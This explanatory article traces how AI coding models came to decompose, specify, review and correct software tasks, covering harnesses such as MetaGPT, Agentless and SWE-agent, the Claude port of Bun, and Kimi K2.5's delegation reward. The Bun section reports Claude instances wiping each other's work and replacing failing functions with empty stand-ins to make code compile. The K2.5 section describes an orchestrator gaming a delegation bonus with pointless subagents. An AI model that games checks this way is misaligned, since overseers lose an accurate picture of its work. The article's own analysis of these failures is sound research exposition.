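# How AI coding models came to break down, specify, review and correct software tasks: trained skills or by-products of better reasoning

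## What are these skills, and how did human-built harnesses supply them?

AI coding models are large language models (systems trained to predict and produce text) that write and change computer programs. Early ones completed a line or a function, and programmers did the rest. By 2026, a model may be given a one-sentence goal and then divide up the work, specify what the result must do, write the code, test it and fix what fails. In the years between, ordinary programs written by people did much of the dividing and checking, and used a model for single steps. Developers may have deliberately trained models to take over this work, or models may have gained the ability as their general reasoning improved. The explanation may differ from one skill to another.

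### Four skills in one small job

Suppose users log in to a web application with an email address and a password, and its owner asks for a way to reset forgotten passwords.

*Decomposition* means splitting a task into parts that workers can do separately, and deciding what order to do them in and who does each. Here the parts are a database table for one-time reset codes, a page where the user asks for a link, the code that sends the email, and a page for choosing the new password. The table comes first because the rest depends on it. Two people could build the two pages at the same time.

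A *specification* is a description, written before the code, of what the software must do and how to tell when it is done. "Password reset works" is too vague to be a specification. A usable one might require that the reset link expires after thirty minutes and works only once, and that the site gives the same reply whether or not an email address belongs to an account, so that strangers can't find out who is registered. It would also name a test for each requirement.

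*Review* is judging finished code, whether your own or someone else's, and finding its faults. A reviewer of the password code might notice that nothing marks a reset code as used, so the link works a second time.

*Correction* is repairing a fault someone has noticed without making other things worse. Deleting the code when the user saves the new password is better than the more obvious repair of deleting it as soon as the page opens. Some mail systems automatically open every link to scan it for malware, which would delete the code before the user clicked.

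A language model of 2023 could attempt each of these skills if a prompt asked for it. A *harness* supplied that prompt at the right moment. It is the program around a model that gives it tools, sets the order of steps, manages its context (the text available to the model when it produces its next output) and checks that output. A minimal harness sends the owner's request to the model and saves the reply in a file. A bigger one leaves the model unchanged but prompts it for a specification first and then for code, runs the tests, and pastes any error messages into a new prompt.

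### A to-do list in a loop

BabyAGI, which the venture investor Yohei Nakajima published in 2023, was among the simplest harnesses to attract wide attention. According to Fortune (2023), Nakajima had watched people use ChatGPT as a startup "co-founder" and wanted to automate a whole company, but later concluded that his prototype worked better as an agent for tasks. He modelled it on his own day. He told Fast Company Middle East that he starts on the first item of his to-do list each morning, adds items as they come up, and reorders the list at night.

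Stryker's *What is BabyAGI?* describes a short script that takes an objective from the user and repeats a cycle. The model carries out a task, the script stores the result in a database so it can fetch related text later, and the model proposes new tasks based on that result and re-ranks the task list. The cycle ends when the list is empty or a stop condition is met.

The model wrote the items on BabyAGI's task list, but Nakajima's script required the list, prompted the model for new items after every result, and then had the list re-ranked. Even in 2023, models had some ability to carry out a skill when asked, but the harness determined when to use it. BabyAGI's cycle had no step for the other skills, so a run ended when the list was empty, even if the password page didn't work.

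AutoGPT, another open-source program of 2023, also kept a model working in a loop towards a goal. In *MetaGPT*, Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) compared it with their own, rival system on seven features and credited it with only one, code generation. By their account, it had no built-in step for writing requirements, technical design or code review, though a user could still have asked it to review its work.

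### A software company made of prompts

MetaGPT built in the missing steps by copying the procedures of a software firm. Each of its five roles is essentially a prompt with a name, a profile, a goal and some constraints, plus a few tools. For the password request, the Product Manager writes a requirements document with user stories. The Architect turns that into a list of files, data structures and interfaces. The Project Manager hands out tasks, the Engineer writes the code, and the QA Engineer writes test cases. The roles exchange documents and diagrams in fixed formats instead of chatting, because Hong and colleagues expected free conversation between models to distort information as it was passed along.

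In this design, people decided when the models would use each of the four skills. The specification comes before the code because the harness does not start the Architect until the requirements exist. In the correction loop, the Engineer writes and runs unit tests, reads the errors and tries again, up to three times. Hong and colleagues added this loop after their first version, in which models only read the code over, had missed errors. Running the code raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt by 4.2 percentage points on HumanEval and 5.4 on MBPP, two sets of short programming exercises.

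They also removed roles to see what each contributed. With the Engineer alone, the software scored 1.0 for executability on a scale from 1 (does not work) to 4 (flawless), and people had to correct it by hand ten times. Adding the Product Manager raised the score to 2.0 and cut the corrections to 6.5. Adding the Architect and Project Manager as well raised the score to 4.0 and cut the corrections to 2.5. The comparison rests on two tasks, so the exact numbers mean little. Still, the same system wrote a helpful requirements document when told to and produced broken software when told only to engineer it, so the instruction made the difference.

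ChatDev, from the same summer, also simulated a software company, but its agents worked by talking to each other. *ChatDev* (2023) describes a chain of conversations that follows the old "waterfall" model of software development, from design to coding to testing. The testing phase is divided into a review that reads the code and a system test that runs it. *Think-on-Process* (2024) lists ChatDev's seven roles, which include a chief executive, a programmer, a reviewer and a tester.

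A fixed organisation chart has an obvious drawback. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) reran the original MetaGPT code and reports that files ended up where the Architect's early design had put them, not where the task required them, because each role worked from the previous role's output and never looked at the task environment.

### A fixed route for repairs, and a looser one

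By 2024, attention had moved from writing small programs from scratch to changing large existing ones. The usual benchmark was SWE-bench, a set of real problem reports from public Python projects. For each report, a system has to change the project's code so that hidden tests pass. SWE-bench Lite is a subset of 300 reports.

Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether a model needed any say in the order of steps. They thought not, given what models could then do. Agents took 30 or 40 turns over a problem, misused their tools, and tended to build on an early mistake instead of noticing it. So Agentless follows one route every time:

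1. **Locate.** The model sees the tree of file names and picks suspicious files, with help from a text search. It then sees only the headings of the classes and functions in those files and picks some of them, and finally reads that code and names the places to edit.
2. **Repair.** The model draws four sets of edit locations and writes ten patches (small proposed changes) for each, forty in all.
3. **Validate.** The model writes tests meant to reproduce the reported fault, and the harness keeps one that does show the fault in the unrepaired code. The harness runs this and the project's existing tests on every patch, discards the worse ones, and submits the patch that occurs most often among the rest.

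In Agentless, the designers supplied the whole decomposition and most of the review, since running tests and counting votes requires no judgement from the model. The system chooses among candidate patches instead of correcting them, and *PatchPilot* (2025) points out that it cannot go back and refine a patch when the candidates fail validation. The model did write the reproduction test, which is a small part of a specification, but it did this poorly. It produced a test that showed the fault for 213 of the 300 problems, but only 94 of those tests accepted the project developers' own fix. Some of the problem reports contained too little information.

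Even so, Agentless with GPT-4o solved 32 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, the best result among open-source systems at the time, at about $0.70 a problem.

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), published two months earlier, took the opposite approach and let the model choose every command. At each turn, the model writes a short thought and one action, then sees the result before choosing again. The researchers designed the tools, which included a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, a search that returns at most 50 results, and a linter (a program that spots errors in code without running it) to reject edits that would break the syntax. With GPT-4 Turbo, this setup solved 18 per cent of SWE-bench Lite, against 11 per cent for the same model with an ordinary command line.

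The runs followed a common order, although nobody had fixed one. The model usually began by reproducing the fault or searching for its location, and from about the fifth turn it mostly alternated between editing and running code. This is close to the Agentless route. Some of the order may have come from the instructions and worked demonstration that Yang and colleagues gave the model, rather than from what it already knew about organising a repair. Without the demonstration, the score fell to 16.3 per cent. The model was plainly weak at correction. An attempt at an edit had a 90.5 per cent chance of eventually succeeding, but after a single failure the chance dropped to 57.2 per cent.

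In the comparison that Xia and colleagues compiled, SWE-agent reached 23 per cent with a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at more than twice the cost of Agentless. Because the models differ and Agentless chose among forty patches, the gap does not measure planning ability. It does show that in mid-2024 a designer could fix the order of steps, instead of letting the model choose it, without getting worse results. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reused a simplified form of this fixed sequence and applied reinforcement learning only to the repair step. A model trained that way practises writing patches but not deciding what to do next.

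### Porting Bun, 2026

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand, and it suffered from crashes and leaks when someone forgot to do so. In May 2026 he had Anthropic's model Claude translate it into Rust, whose compiler rejects many such errors. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that the translation covered 1,448 Zig files and took eleven days, using about 50 "dynamic workflows" and, at the peak, some 64 instances of Claude working together.

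Anthropic's documentation for its coding tool Claude Code defines a dynamic workflow as a script that directs many subagents, model instances that each carry out one part of a job. Claude writes the script and a separate program runs it, so the workflow is a harness written by the model. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes Claude as planning, breaking the work into subtasks and distributing them, which suggests that the model organised itself in the port. Sumner's own account of the port divides the credit differently.

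| Skill | What Sumner decided | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Translate everything at once and mechanically; try three files first; get the code to compile, then simple commands to run, then the tests to pass | Wrote and edited the workflow scripts; worked out where code with circular dependencies should go |
| Specification | Keep Bun's behaviour and its existing test suite; settle in about three hours of discussion how Zig patterns map to Rust | Wrote the discussion up as a porting guide; proposed how long each piece of memory should stay valid |
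| Review | Give each implementer at least two reviewers with separate contexts and orders to find faults; read samples himself | Reviewed every line before committing it |
| Correction | Add a separate fixer after each review; change the workflow when a fault kept recurring | Repaired about 16,000 compiler errors, then the failing tests |

The reviews caught real faults. In one case, the new code handed memory to a library that would release it later, then also released it itself. The code compiled and looked plausible. The reviewing instance, which saw only the change and not the reasoning behind it, identified the double release and proposed a fix.

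Claude did less well when it had to interpret an instruction itself. Soon after the full run began, instances sharing one copy of the project started running commands that set aside or wiped out each other's work, and Sumner changed the workflow to forbid those commands. When asked to get every unit of the code to compile, Claude replaced failing functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the behaviour stopped within hours. That rule is a piece of specification, which a person supplied after seeing what happened without it.

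Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a model that was not yet public. Willison (2026) inspected his own copy of Claude Code and found an unreleased version of Bun inside it, as Sumner had claimed. This confirms that the port shipped, but not how much supervision it took. The job was also unusually well specified, with a test suite of over a million checks that did not depend on the language Bun was written in. Even so, Sumner counts 19 known regressions (things that worked before the port and broke after it), all since fixed.

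The loop of implementer, reviewers and fixer resembles MetaGPT's. In 2023 a programmer had to build such an arrangement in code, whereas Sumner described his in a few sentences and Claude turned them into a working harness. Claude Code also has a setting in which Claude decides when a task warrants a workflow, but the Bun port doesn't test that ability, because Sumner made the decision. Anthropic mentions a script-writing reference that Claude uses for workflows, so Claude still gets some of its guidance from text written beforehand.

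### Where a model could have learned it

Whatever the prompt and the harness do not supply has to come from training, which usually runs through four stages.

In *pre-training*, the first stage, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of text and code. Training adjusts the model to minimize the sum of −log *p*(token | everything before it). The result is a *base model*. The training text can include design documents, bug reports and arguments between reviewers as well as finished programs, so it may contain examples of all four skills before anyone tries to teach them.

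*Mid-training* continues the same exercise on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data, such as whole code projects or worked solutions. Developers differ on where this stage begins and ends. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate chosen examples of good responses. A developer who wants the model to write a plan before it writes code can include plans in those examples.

*Reinforcement learning* replaces examples with attempts. The model tries a task many times, something scores each try, and training makes the better-scoring tries more probable. With an *outcome reward* the score depends only on whether the whole task succeeded: say, 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. In a common form of the method, each attempt pushes the model in proportion to

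(reward − average reward) × the gradient of log *p*(attempt),

where the gradient is the direction of adjustment that would make that attempt more likely. The attempt counts as a whole. Suppose that tries at the password task pass more often when they begin with a list of awkward cases, such as the expired link or the unknown address. Training will then make such lists more frequent, although nobody rewarded a list. It can equally leave a useful habit untouched, if the tests never punish its absence.

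A developer can therefore teach a model a skill through examples or rewards, or the model can acquire it while being rewarded for something else. MetaGPT's written instructions required that requirements come before code and that someone other than the code's author test the result. If a model now does either without such an instruction, how did it learn to?

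## What would count as evidence that a skill emerged?

Suppose a user asks a coding model for a password reset page without giving details, and the model begins by listing edge cases. One observer says its developer trained it to do that, and another says the skill emerged. These two explanations cover at least four different ways the model could have acquired the skill.

### Four origins

The model may have *inherited* the skill. The base model could already write such lists, and later training only made them more frequent.

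The skill may instead be a *by-product* if the lists spread because they helped the model earn an outcome reward on ordinary programming tasks. It then makes sense to say the skill emerged, because the training had another aim.

In *task shaping*, the developer knows that forgetting a case rarely lowers the reward on ordinary tasks, and so picks tasks whose hidden tests check many easily forgotten cases. The reward still depends only on the tests, but the developer chose the tasks so that the skill would increase it. In *targeted training*, the developer writes example lists of cases for the model to imitate, or rewards the list itself.

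Trained and emergent skills should differ in how they appear in the base model, in checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), and in a model retrained with something left out.

| Origin | Base model | Checkpoints after pre-training | Retraining with something left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited skill | Shows the skill occasionally, or when a prompt asks | Present in the first copy, then more frequent | Survives the loss of later stages; weakens if the relevant pre-training text goes |
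| By-product | Shows parts of the skill, seldom the whole | Rises with success on ordinary tasks | Fades without the outcome reward |
| Task shaping | Same as for a by-product | Rises once the chosen tasks enter | Fades when ordinary tasks of similar difficulty replace the chosen ones |
| Targeted training | May lack the skill entirely | Rises once the examples or the special reward enter, even if task success stays flat | Rare or missing, though the model solves other tasks about as well |

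A skill can have more than one of these origins. A model might inherit the ability to list edge cases from pre-training and then get the habit of doing so from outcome rewards. Inherited skills can also be intended. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranks pre-training documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and keeps roughly the top tenth, so a base model trained on them has skills that somebody selected for before any fine-tuning.

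### Ability and habit

A model may be able to review code but never do so unless prompted. In 2023, the harness supplied that prompt. If a newer model reviews its work unprompted, training may have taught it when to review without teaching it how.

Measuring both the ability and the habit is simple in principle. In an invented example, an old model finds the reusable reset link in 60 of 100 trials when told to look for faults, and in 5 of 100 when told only to build the page. Its successor finds it in 62 and 55. The second test, like removing the harness on its own, measures the habit. Anyone who ran only that test would report a large gain in reviewing, even though the model's ability to find the fault had barely changed.

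*Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) applies this distinction in a study of reward training. It examines how models judge whether the evidence for a claim is sufficient, using one "spontaneous" and one "invited" set of prompts. It also includes 281 well-formed claims, on which an objection would be a false alarm. Without these, a model that objected to everything would appear to succeed. The study acknowledges that its outputs are repeats from eight templates rather than independent tasks, and that nobody documented that the training prompts differ from the test prompts.

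### Sampling the base model many times

To find out whether a skill is inherited, one can look for it in the base model, but a single attempt per task will miss anything rare. Researchers therefore use *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. To estimate it for one task, they draw *n* attempts, where *n* is at least *k*, count the *c* that succeed, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

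where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts picked at random from the *n* are all failures. Averaging over tasks gives the benchmark score.

If 4 attempts out of 200 succeed, pass@1, the estimated chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 2 per cent, while pass@100, the estimated chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds, is about 94 per cent. If reinforcement learning then raises pass@1 to 60 per cent but leaves pass@100 unchanged, training probably made a rare success common. A rise in pass@*k* at large *k* suggests that training added something new. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) use pass@128 this way in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* and find both patterns, depending on how hard the tasks are for the base model.

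When *k* is large, a model can also succeed by luck. On a question with four possible answers, sixteen random guesses include the right one 99 per cent of the time. Correct programs are harder to guess, but in a hundred tries a wrong one may pass weak tests. The method also needs a way to check whether each attempt succeeded. Tests can do that for a repair, but a written specification has no such check unless somebody devises one.

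A score of zero is also ambiguous, because in a hundred attempts, a skill that succeeds once in ten thousand usually looks the same as one that isn't there. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) treats every evaluation as a measurement of a real success probability at limited resolution. Its method, PassUntil, keeps sampling until it gets a success.

### Following a skill through training

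Researchers can find out when a skill appeared by testing checkpoints saved during training. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracks the same facts through pre-training using several kinds of question. The model became competent at completing a sentence with a fact after 70,000 training steps, but became competent at verifying a statement only in the third stage of pre-training. The ability to produce an answer can evidently develop long before the ability to judge one, at least for facts. However, the third stage also extended the model's context length, so the timing doesn't show whether the ability to verify came from more training or from a different kind of training.

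Skills can also fade. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, found eight tasks on which Pythia, a model with 12 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), got worse as pre-training went on. A skill that appears during reinforcement learning could therefore be one that the model had earlier and lost. Testing only the finished base model would not reveal this.

Another approach is to train each checkpoint on the task before testing it. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) does this with checkpoints from three model sizes, using models that can't yet do a task to predict when larger ones will be able to.

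### Removing something and retraining

The cleanest way to test whether something caused a skill is to train the model again without it. Zhang, Neubig and Yue built small models so that they knew everything in the training data. They generated arithmetic problems from diagrams of which quantity depends on which, chose the number of operations, and presented the same problems as stories about zoos or schools. This let them vary how much of one setting appeared in pre-training while keeping the later reinforcement learning fixed. The skill carried over to that setting with 1 per cent exposure, but not with 0.1 per cent.

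A reward can be taken apart in the same way. Zhang, Neubig and Yue also trained with

R = α · R_outcome + (1 − α) · R_process,

where the first term scores the final answer and the second scores the steps. Setting α to 1 removes any direct reward for good steps. If good steps still become more common, they are a by-product of rewarding the answers. For coding, the equivalent would be to drop a reward for finding faults and see whether the model still finds them.

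The drawback is that these models have only 100 million parameters and were trained only on made-up arithmetic problems. Hardly anyone can afford to retrain a leading coding model to answer a question about its history. It is also hard to decide what to remove, because programming forums, manuals and code comments all contain discussion of faults, so review data has no clear boundary.

Removing training data can also do damage that has nothing to do with the missing content. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which researchers continued training the model Llama 2 without any English text. It became much worse at working out a task from examples in its prompt. Averaging the model's weights (its parameters) over the course of training restored the later abilities with no English added. The model evidently hadn't needed the English text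 to learn them, but leaving it out had pushed the weights too far from where they started.

Researchers can test for transfer without removing anything. They train a model on, say, mathematics, and then check whether it reviews code better. Any improvement can't come from new review examples, since there were none. But it may come from something other than better reasoning, such as writing longer answers or following instructions more closely. If the base model already had the skill, almost any further training might bring it out. A useful control is a second copy of the model, given the same amount of training on something that requires little reasoning.

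### Giving every model the same practice

Most evidence about coding models consists of scores. One model reviews code better than another, and people look for a reason. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studies a problem with all such comparisons. *Training on the test task* means using knowledge of what an evaluation requires when choosing how to train. For example, a model that has practised thousands of multiple-choice questions will do better on a multiple-choice exam, even if it has never seen any of the exam's questions. Developers seldom disclose how much of this practice a model has had, so the researchers tried to even out these differences by giving every model much more of it.

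They took 56 base models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and two benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. They split the models at November 2023, roughly when developers' reports began to mention practices such as putting instruction examples into pre-training. Then they fitted

accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + noise.

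Here *C* is the computation used for pre-training, *c* is the amount below which models only guess, and *r* is the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is how much higher newer models score than older ones at equal computation. θ was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Next they fine-tuned all 56 models on the same material. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K they used about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models gained the most from this fine-tuning, and the difference shrank to half a point on each benchmark, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

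Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, the researchers gave practice only to copies of the older models. These copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, a lead similar to that of the newer models. Giving both groups further practice removed the difference.

The other experiment used two benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. The newer models had no lead when the score depended on the probability the model assigned to each complete answer. When the same questions were rewritten as multiple choice, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. They had become better at the multiple-choice format, and this lead too disappeared after practice.

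The method assumes that practice stops helping after a point and that every model reached that point. On two harder benchmarks, the lead shrank but didn't disappear. It fell from 3.6 points to 2.4 on MMLU Pro and from 1.6 to 1.3 on the hardest problems in MATH. MMLU Pro offers ten answers per question, while the practice questions mostly had four. When the researchers cut the test to four answers, the lead fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. A gap that remains after equal training may therefore only mean that the practice didn't match the test.

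### A worked example: from 20 points to 4

In a hypothetical test of code review, models A and B each look for faults planted in 500 program changes, one per change. A finds 60 per cent of the faults and B finds 40 per cent. Both then train on the same 20,000 worked reviews, none of them from the test. Afterwards, A finds 70 per cent and B finds 66 per cent.

So most of A's 20-point lead came from preparation that B lacked and could quickly acquire, and a deeper understanding of programs can't explain all of it. But the result doesn't show how A got that preparation. Its developer may have trained it on reviews or chosen tasks where reviewing helped, or A may have picked up the skill while learning to pass tests. B could catch up after the same course in each case, so the result isn't evidence of targeted training, though people easily mistake it for that.

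The other 4 points may be due to chance, because with 500 changes and two independent samples, the 95 per cent margin on the difference is about 6 points either way. If a larger test confirmed the 4-point gap, it could reflect better reasoning in A, or reviews that suited A better than B. A user who has to pick a model today and can't retrain it still faces the full 20-point gap.

The choice of practice material can affect the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections in turn, and its score on the MATH500 benchmark varied by more than 16 points. They propose a method that needs no such collection. The model first gets reinforcement learning on a single question with its answer, which teaches it the format. It then trains on the test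 questions without their answers and is rewarded for giving its most frequent answer to each.

They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, and to several versions that other groups had trained further. Those versions had led the base model by 27 points on average, but the lead nearly vanished afterwards. This suggests that the base model already had most of the ability and lacked familiarity with the task. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a stronger model's outputs, kept an advantage, so familiarity doesn't explain every gain from later training. Majority voting works for mathematics because correct answers match, but two good reviews of the same program seldom do. Wang and Heckel's version of the test would therefore need changes before it could settle anything about review.

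### Comparing a skill with general capability

If reviewing code depends mostly on reasoning, models that do better on other tasks should also be better reviewers. One can test this by collecting many models' scores on many tasks, calculating the single factor that accounts for most of the differences between the models, and checking whether review scores rise with it. A model that reviews far better than its score on that factor predicts was probably trained specifically to review code.

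Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, show how much preparation distorts such a comparison. They ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Average agreement was 0.52 for the models as released and 0.76 after they fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's training questions. After fine-tuning, a single factor accounted for 86 per cent of the variation in scores. They suggest that the smaller factors visible before fine-tuning may reflect task-specific training.

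This suggests a shared underlying capability, but it is weak evidence about where a particular skill came from. A developer with a large budget can improve a model's general reasoning and train it on code review in the same year. Review scores would then follow the general factor closely even if the skill came entirely from targeted training. Most of the 24 benchmarks are also multiple choice, none of them tests programming, and no model in the study has more than 14 billion parameters. Whether the ability to split up a software project belongs to the same factor is an open question.

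### The quarrel over "emergent abilities"

An older meaning of "emergent" can cause confusion here. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. For example, GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on a set of simple sums, but scores rose sharply at that size. Other studies, as *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out, use the word for abilities that nobody explicitly trained. An ability can meet either definition without meeting the other.

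Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo objected in 2023 that the jumps may result from how answers are scored. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) recounts their argument that all-or-nothing scores produce apparent jumps, while continuous scores show steady progress. Suppose an answer has twenty tokens and all of them must be right. If the model's accuracy on each token rises from 80 to 95 per cent, its chance of a perfect answer rises from about 1 per cent to 36 per cent. Wei and colleagues had already raised this possibility, but thought it an incomplete explanation because jumps also appear on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

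Later work hasn't settled the dispute. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plots performance against pre-training loss (how badly a model predicts text) instead of model size, and still finds thresholds. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a model can't solve at all without a minimum number of layers, so at least one jump is real.

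Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the jump in MMLU performance remained when they used a continuous score. However, after practice on 64,000 examples, models began to beat guessing with about a twentieth of the computation they had needed before. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

The dispute matters less for coding skills than it may seem, because the shape of a skill's growth curve is poor evidence of its origin. Targeted training can produce a sudden jump, and a skill that is a by-product of better reasoning can improve smoothly.

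### Reading what developers disclose

Outsiders usually can't retrain a commercial model, and often can't sample its base model or see its checkpoints, so they have to rely on the finished model and what the developer writes about it. A plain statement that a company rewarded its model for delegating work is good evidence of targeted training, though it doesn't show how much of the skill the reward produced. If the company doesn't mention such a reward, that is very little evidence that it didn't use one. *Position: Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that most models have no public figures even for the overlap between their training and test data, which nobody can measure directly without access to the training data.

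Careful disclosure often helps answer only a narrower question than whether a skill emerged. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. This check guards against memorised answers, but a model could pass it and still have practised the same kind of task 1,535 times, a problem that equal training exposes.

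*Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (2023) sets a much stricter standard for proving that a property is emergent. One would have to show that nothing in the training data could have been the basis for it, and the paper finds no method for doing so. By that standard, nobody could show that any of the four coding skills emerged, since pre-training text is full of plans, specifications, reviews and repairs. Showing that a skill is a by-product requires only evidence that it grew under training with another aim, and that it grows under such training even when nobody has chosen the tasks to encourage it.

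## Were models trained to split up and delegate tasks?

At least one model, Kimi K2.5, was trained to assign parts of a task to other model instances. Its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, published the reward it used in a technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Other groups got models to delegate by prompting them, having them imitate a stronger model, or searching for a good team of subagents. Comparing these methods helps distinguish the ability to divide a task from the habit of doing so.

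### An orchestrator with frozen subagents

An *orchestrator* is the model instance that divides a task and assigns the parts to subagents. K2.5's orchestrator can search the web, browse and run code itself, and it has two tools for delegation. One creates a subagent with a name and a description of its role. The other sends that subagent a task and returns the result in a single message. Nobody defines the roles in advance, so the orchestrator has to decide whether to delegate, how many parts to make, and what information to give each subagent. According to Kimi's announcement, it can direct up to 100 subagents.

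In this part of the training, reinforcement learning changed only the orchestrator. The subagents ran on frozen checkpoints saved earlier. Moonshot started with small models as subagents and later replaced them with larger ones. The orchestrator received the subagents' answers in the same way as search results.

Moonshot gives two reasons for freezing the subagents. The first is that credit is hard to assign. Suppose an orchestrator sends three subagents to look up prices, and one misreads a page, so the final answer is wrong. An outcome reward of 0 would discourage everything the orchestrator and subagents did, including two correct searches and a sensible division of the work. Similarly, a right answer could reinforce one subagent's mistake if another subagent happened to make up for it. The second reason is instability. If the subagents kept changing, a way of dividing the work that succeeded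 early in training might fail later because of those changes.

Freezing the subagents also makes the result somewhat easier to interpret, because any improvement while they stay the same must come from the orchestrator. But over the whole of training, some of the improvement may come from the switch to larger subagents, and some from the orchestrator's own searches, since it can use the tools directly.

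### Paying for delegation, then stopping

The reward for each attempt has three parts:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf.

The last term, r_perf, scores the final result. r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, and r_finish rewards it based on the share of assigned subtasks that the subagents complete. The two λs are the weights on these bonuses.

Moonshot added r_parallel to prevent what it calls *serial collapse*, in which the orchestrator settles into doing everything itself. An outcome reward could cause this. In a hypothetical example, the orchestrator early in training succeeds in 50 per cent of attempts when it works alone but 30 per cent when it delegates, because it still gives its subagents vague instructions. If each success earns a reward of 1, delegating attempts score below average, so training makes them rarer. The orchestrator then never gets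 the practice that might have raised their success rate to 70 per cent. A bonus of 0.3 for delegating raises the average reward of those attempts from 0.3 to 0.6, above the 0.5 for working alone, so the orchestrator keeps practising.

The orchestrator can also earn the bonus by launching many subagents with nothing useful to do. Moonshot calls this *spurious parallelism*, and r_finish is meant to prevent it by rewarding subtasks that subagents finish. It can't fully prevent this, since a pointless subtask may be very easy to finish. Only r_perf depends on whether dividing the task helped.

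Moonshot reduced both λs to zero during training, so by the end the orchestrator received no reward simply for delegating. Its training curves show accuracy and the amount of parallel work rising together. If the bonus alone had sustained delegation, delegation would probably have declined as the bonus shrank. However, a model can keep a rewarded behavior after the reward ends if the behavior does no harm, so the curves don't prove that every subagent was useful.

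### Counting only the longest branch

Moonshot also limited how many steps an attempt could take, and counted them in a way that favours parallel work. It divides an attempt into stages. In each stage the orchestrator acts, and it may start a group of subagents that run at the same time. The number of *critical steps* is

Σₜ (S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t)),

where S_main(t) is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage *t*, and S_sub,i(t) is the number taken by subagent *i*. Only the slowest subagent in each stage counts.

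Suppose a job takes one agent 52 steps. An orchestrator spends one step dividing it among three subagents, which need 10, 12 and 30 steps. The division takes 1 + 30 = 31 critical steps, because only the longest subagent's steps are added to the orchestrator's. If the orchestrator divides the same work into parts of 18, 17 and 17 steps, it takes 1 + 18 = 19. Only the even division would finish within a limit of 25 critical steps. If Moonshot had counted every agent's steps, both divisions would have totaled 53, one more than a single agent working alone.

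The order of the subtasks also matters. In the password example, say the database table takes 6 steps, each of the two pages 15, and the email code 10. If the orchestrator has the table made first and then starts the other three together, the work takes (1 + 6) + (1 + 15) = 23 critical steps, against 46 for one agent. Starting all four at once would take only 16, but the pages might then be written for a different table from the one the first subagent was still designing. Rewarding a low step count alone would encourage this mistake, so the outcome reward has to discourage it.

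The training tasks also encouraged delegation. Moonshot wrote synthetic prompts that required searching many independent sources or following several lines of reasoning, and added jobs such as analysing long documents and downloading large numbers of files. One agent working alone would struggle to finish these within its limits on steps and tool calls. The prompts never tell the model to work in parallel, but Moonshot shaped the tasks to favour it and also rewarded delegation directly. According to Kimi's announcement, the step limit is there to "force parallel strategies to emerge", which is a loose use of "emerge" because the developer was rewarding that behaviour.

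K2.5 still gets some encouragement to delegate after training. In the evaluation setup, the description of the task-assignment tool advises launching several agents at once whenever possible. In one demonstration, K2.5 analyses 24 hours of video-game footage by creating 32 subagents, one for each file. Its printed reasoning cites a project instruction file that calls for parallel subagents on large videos. Because K2.5 was following instructions it had read, the demonstration provides little evidence about whether it would have delegated unprompted.

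### What serial collapse does and doesn't imply

Moonshot gave K2.5 a separate bonus for delegating, which would have been unnecessary if rewarding the outcome had reliably taught the model to delegate. Kimi's announcement also describes a common failure, serial collapse, in which the model uses a single agent even though it could run several in parallel. This is evidence that delegation was not simply a by-product of learning to complete tasks, at least in this setup.

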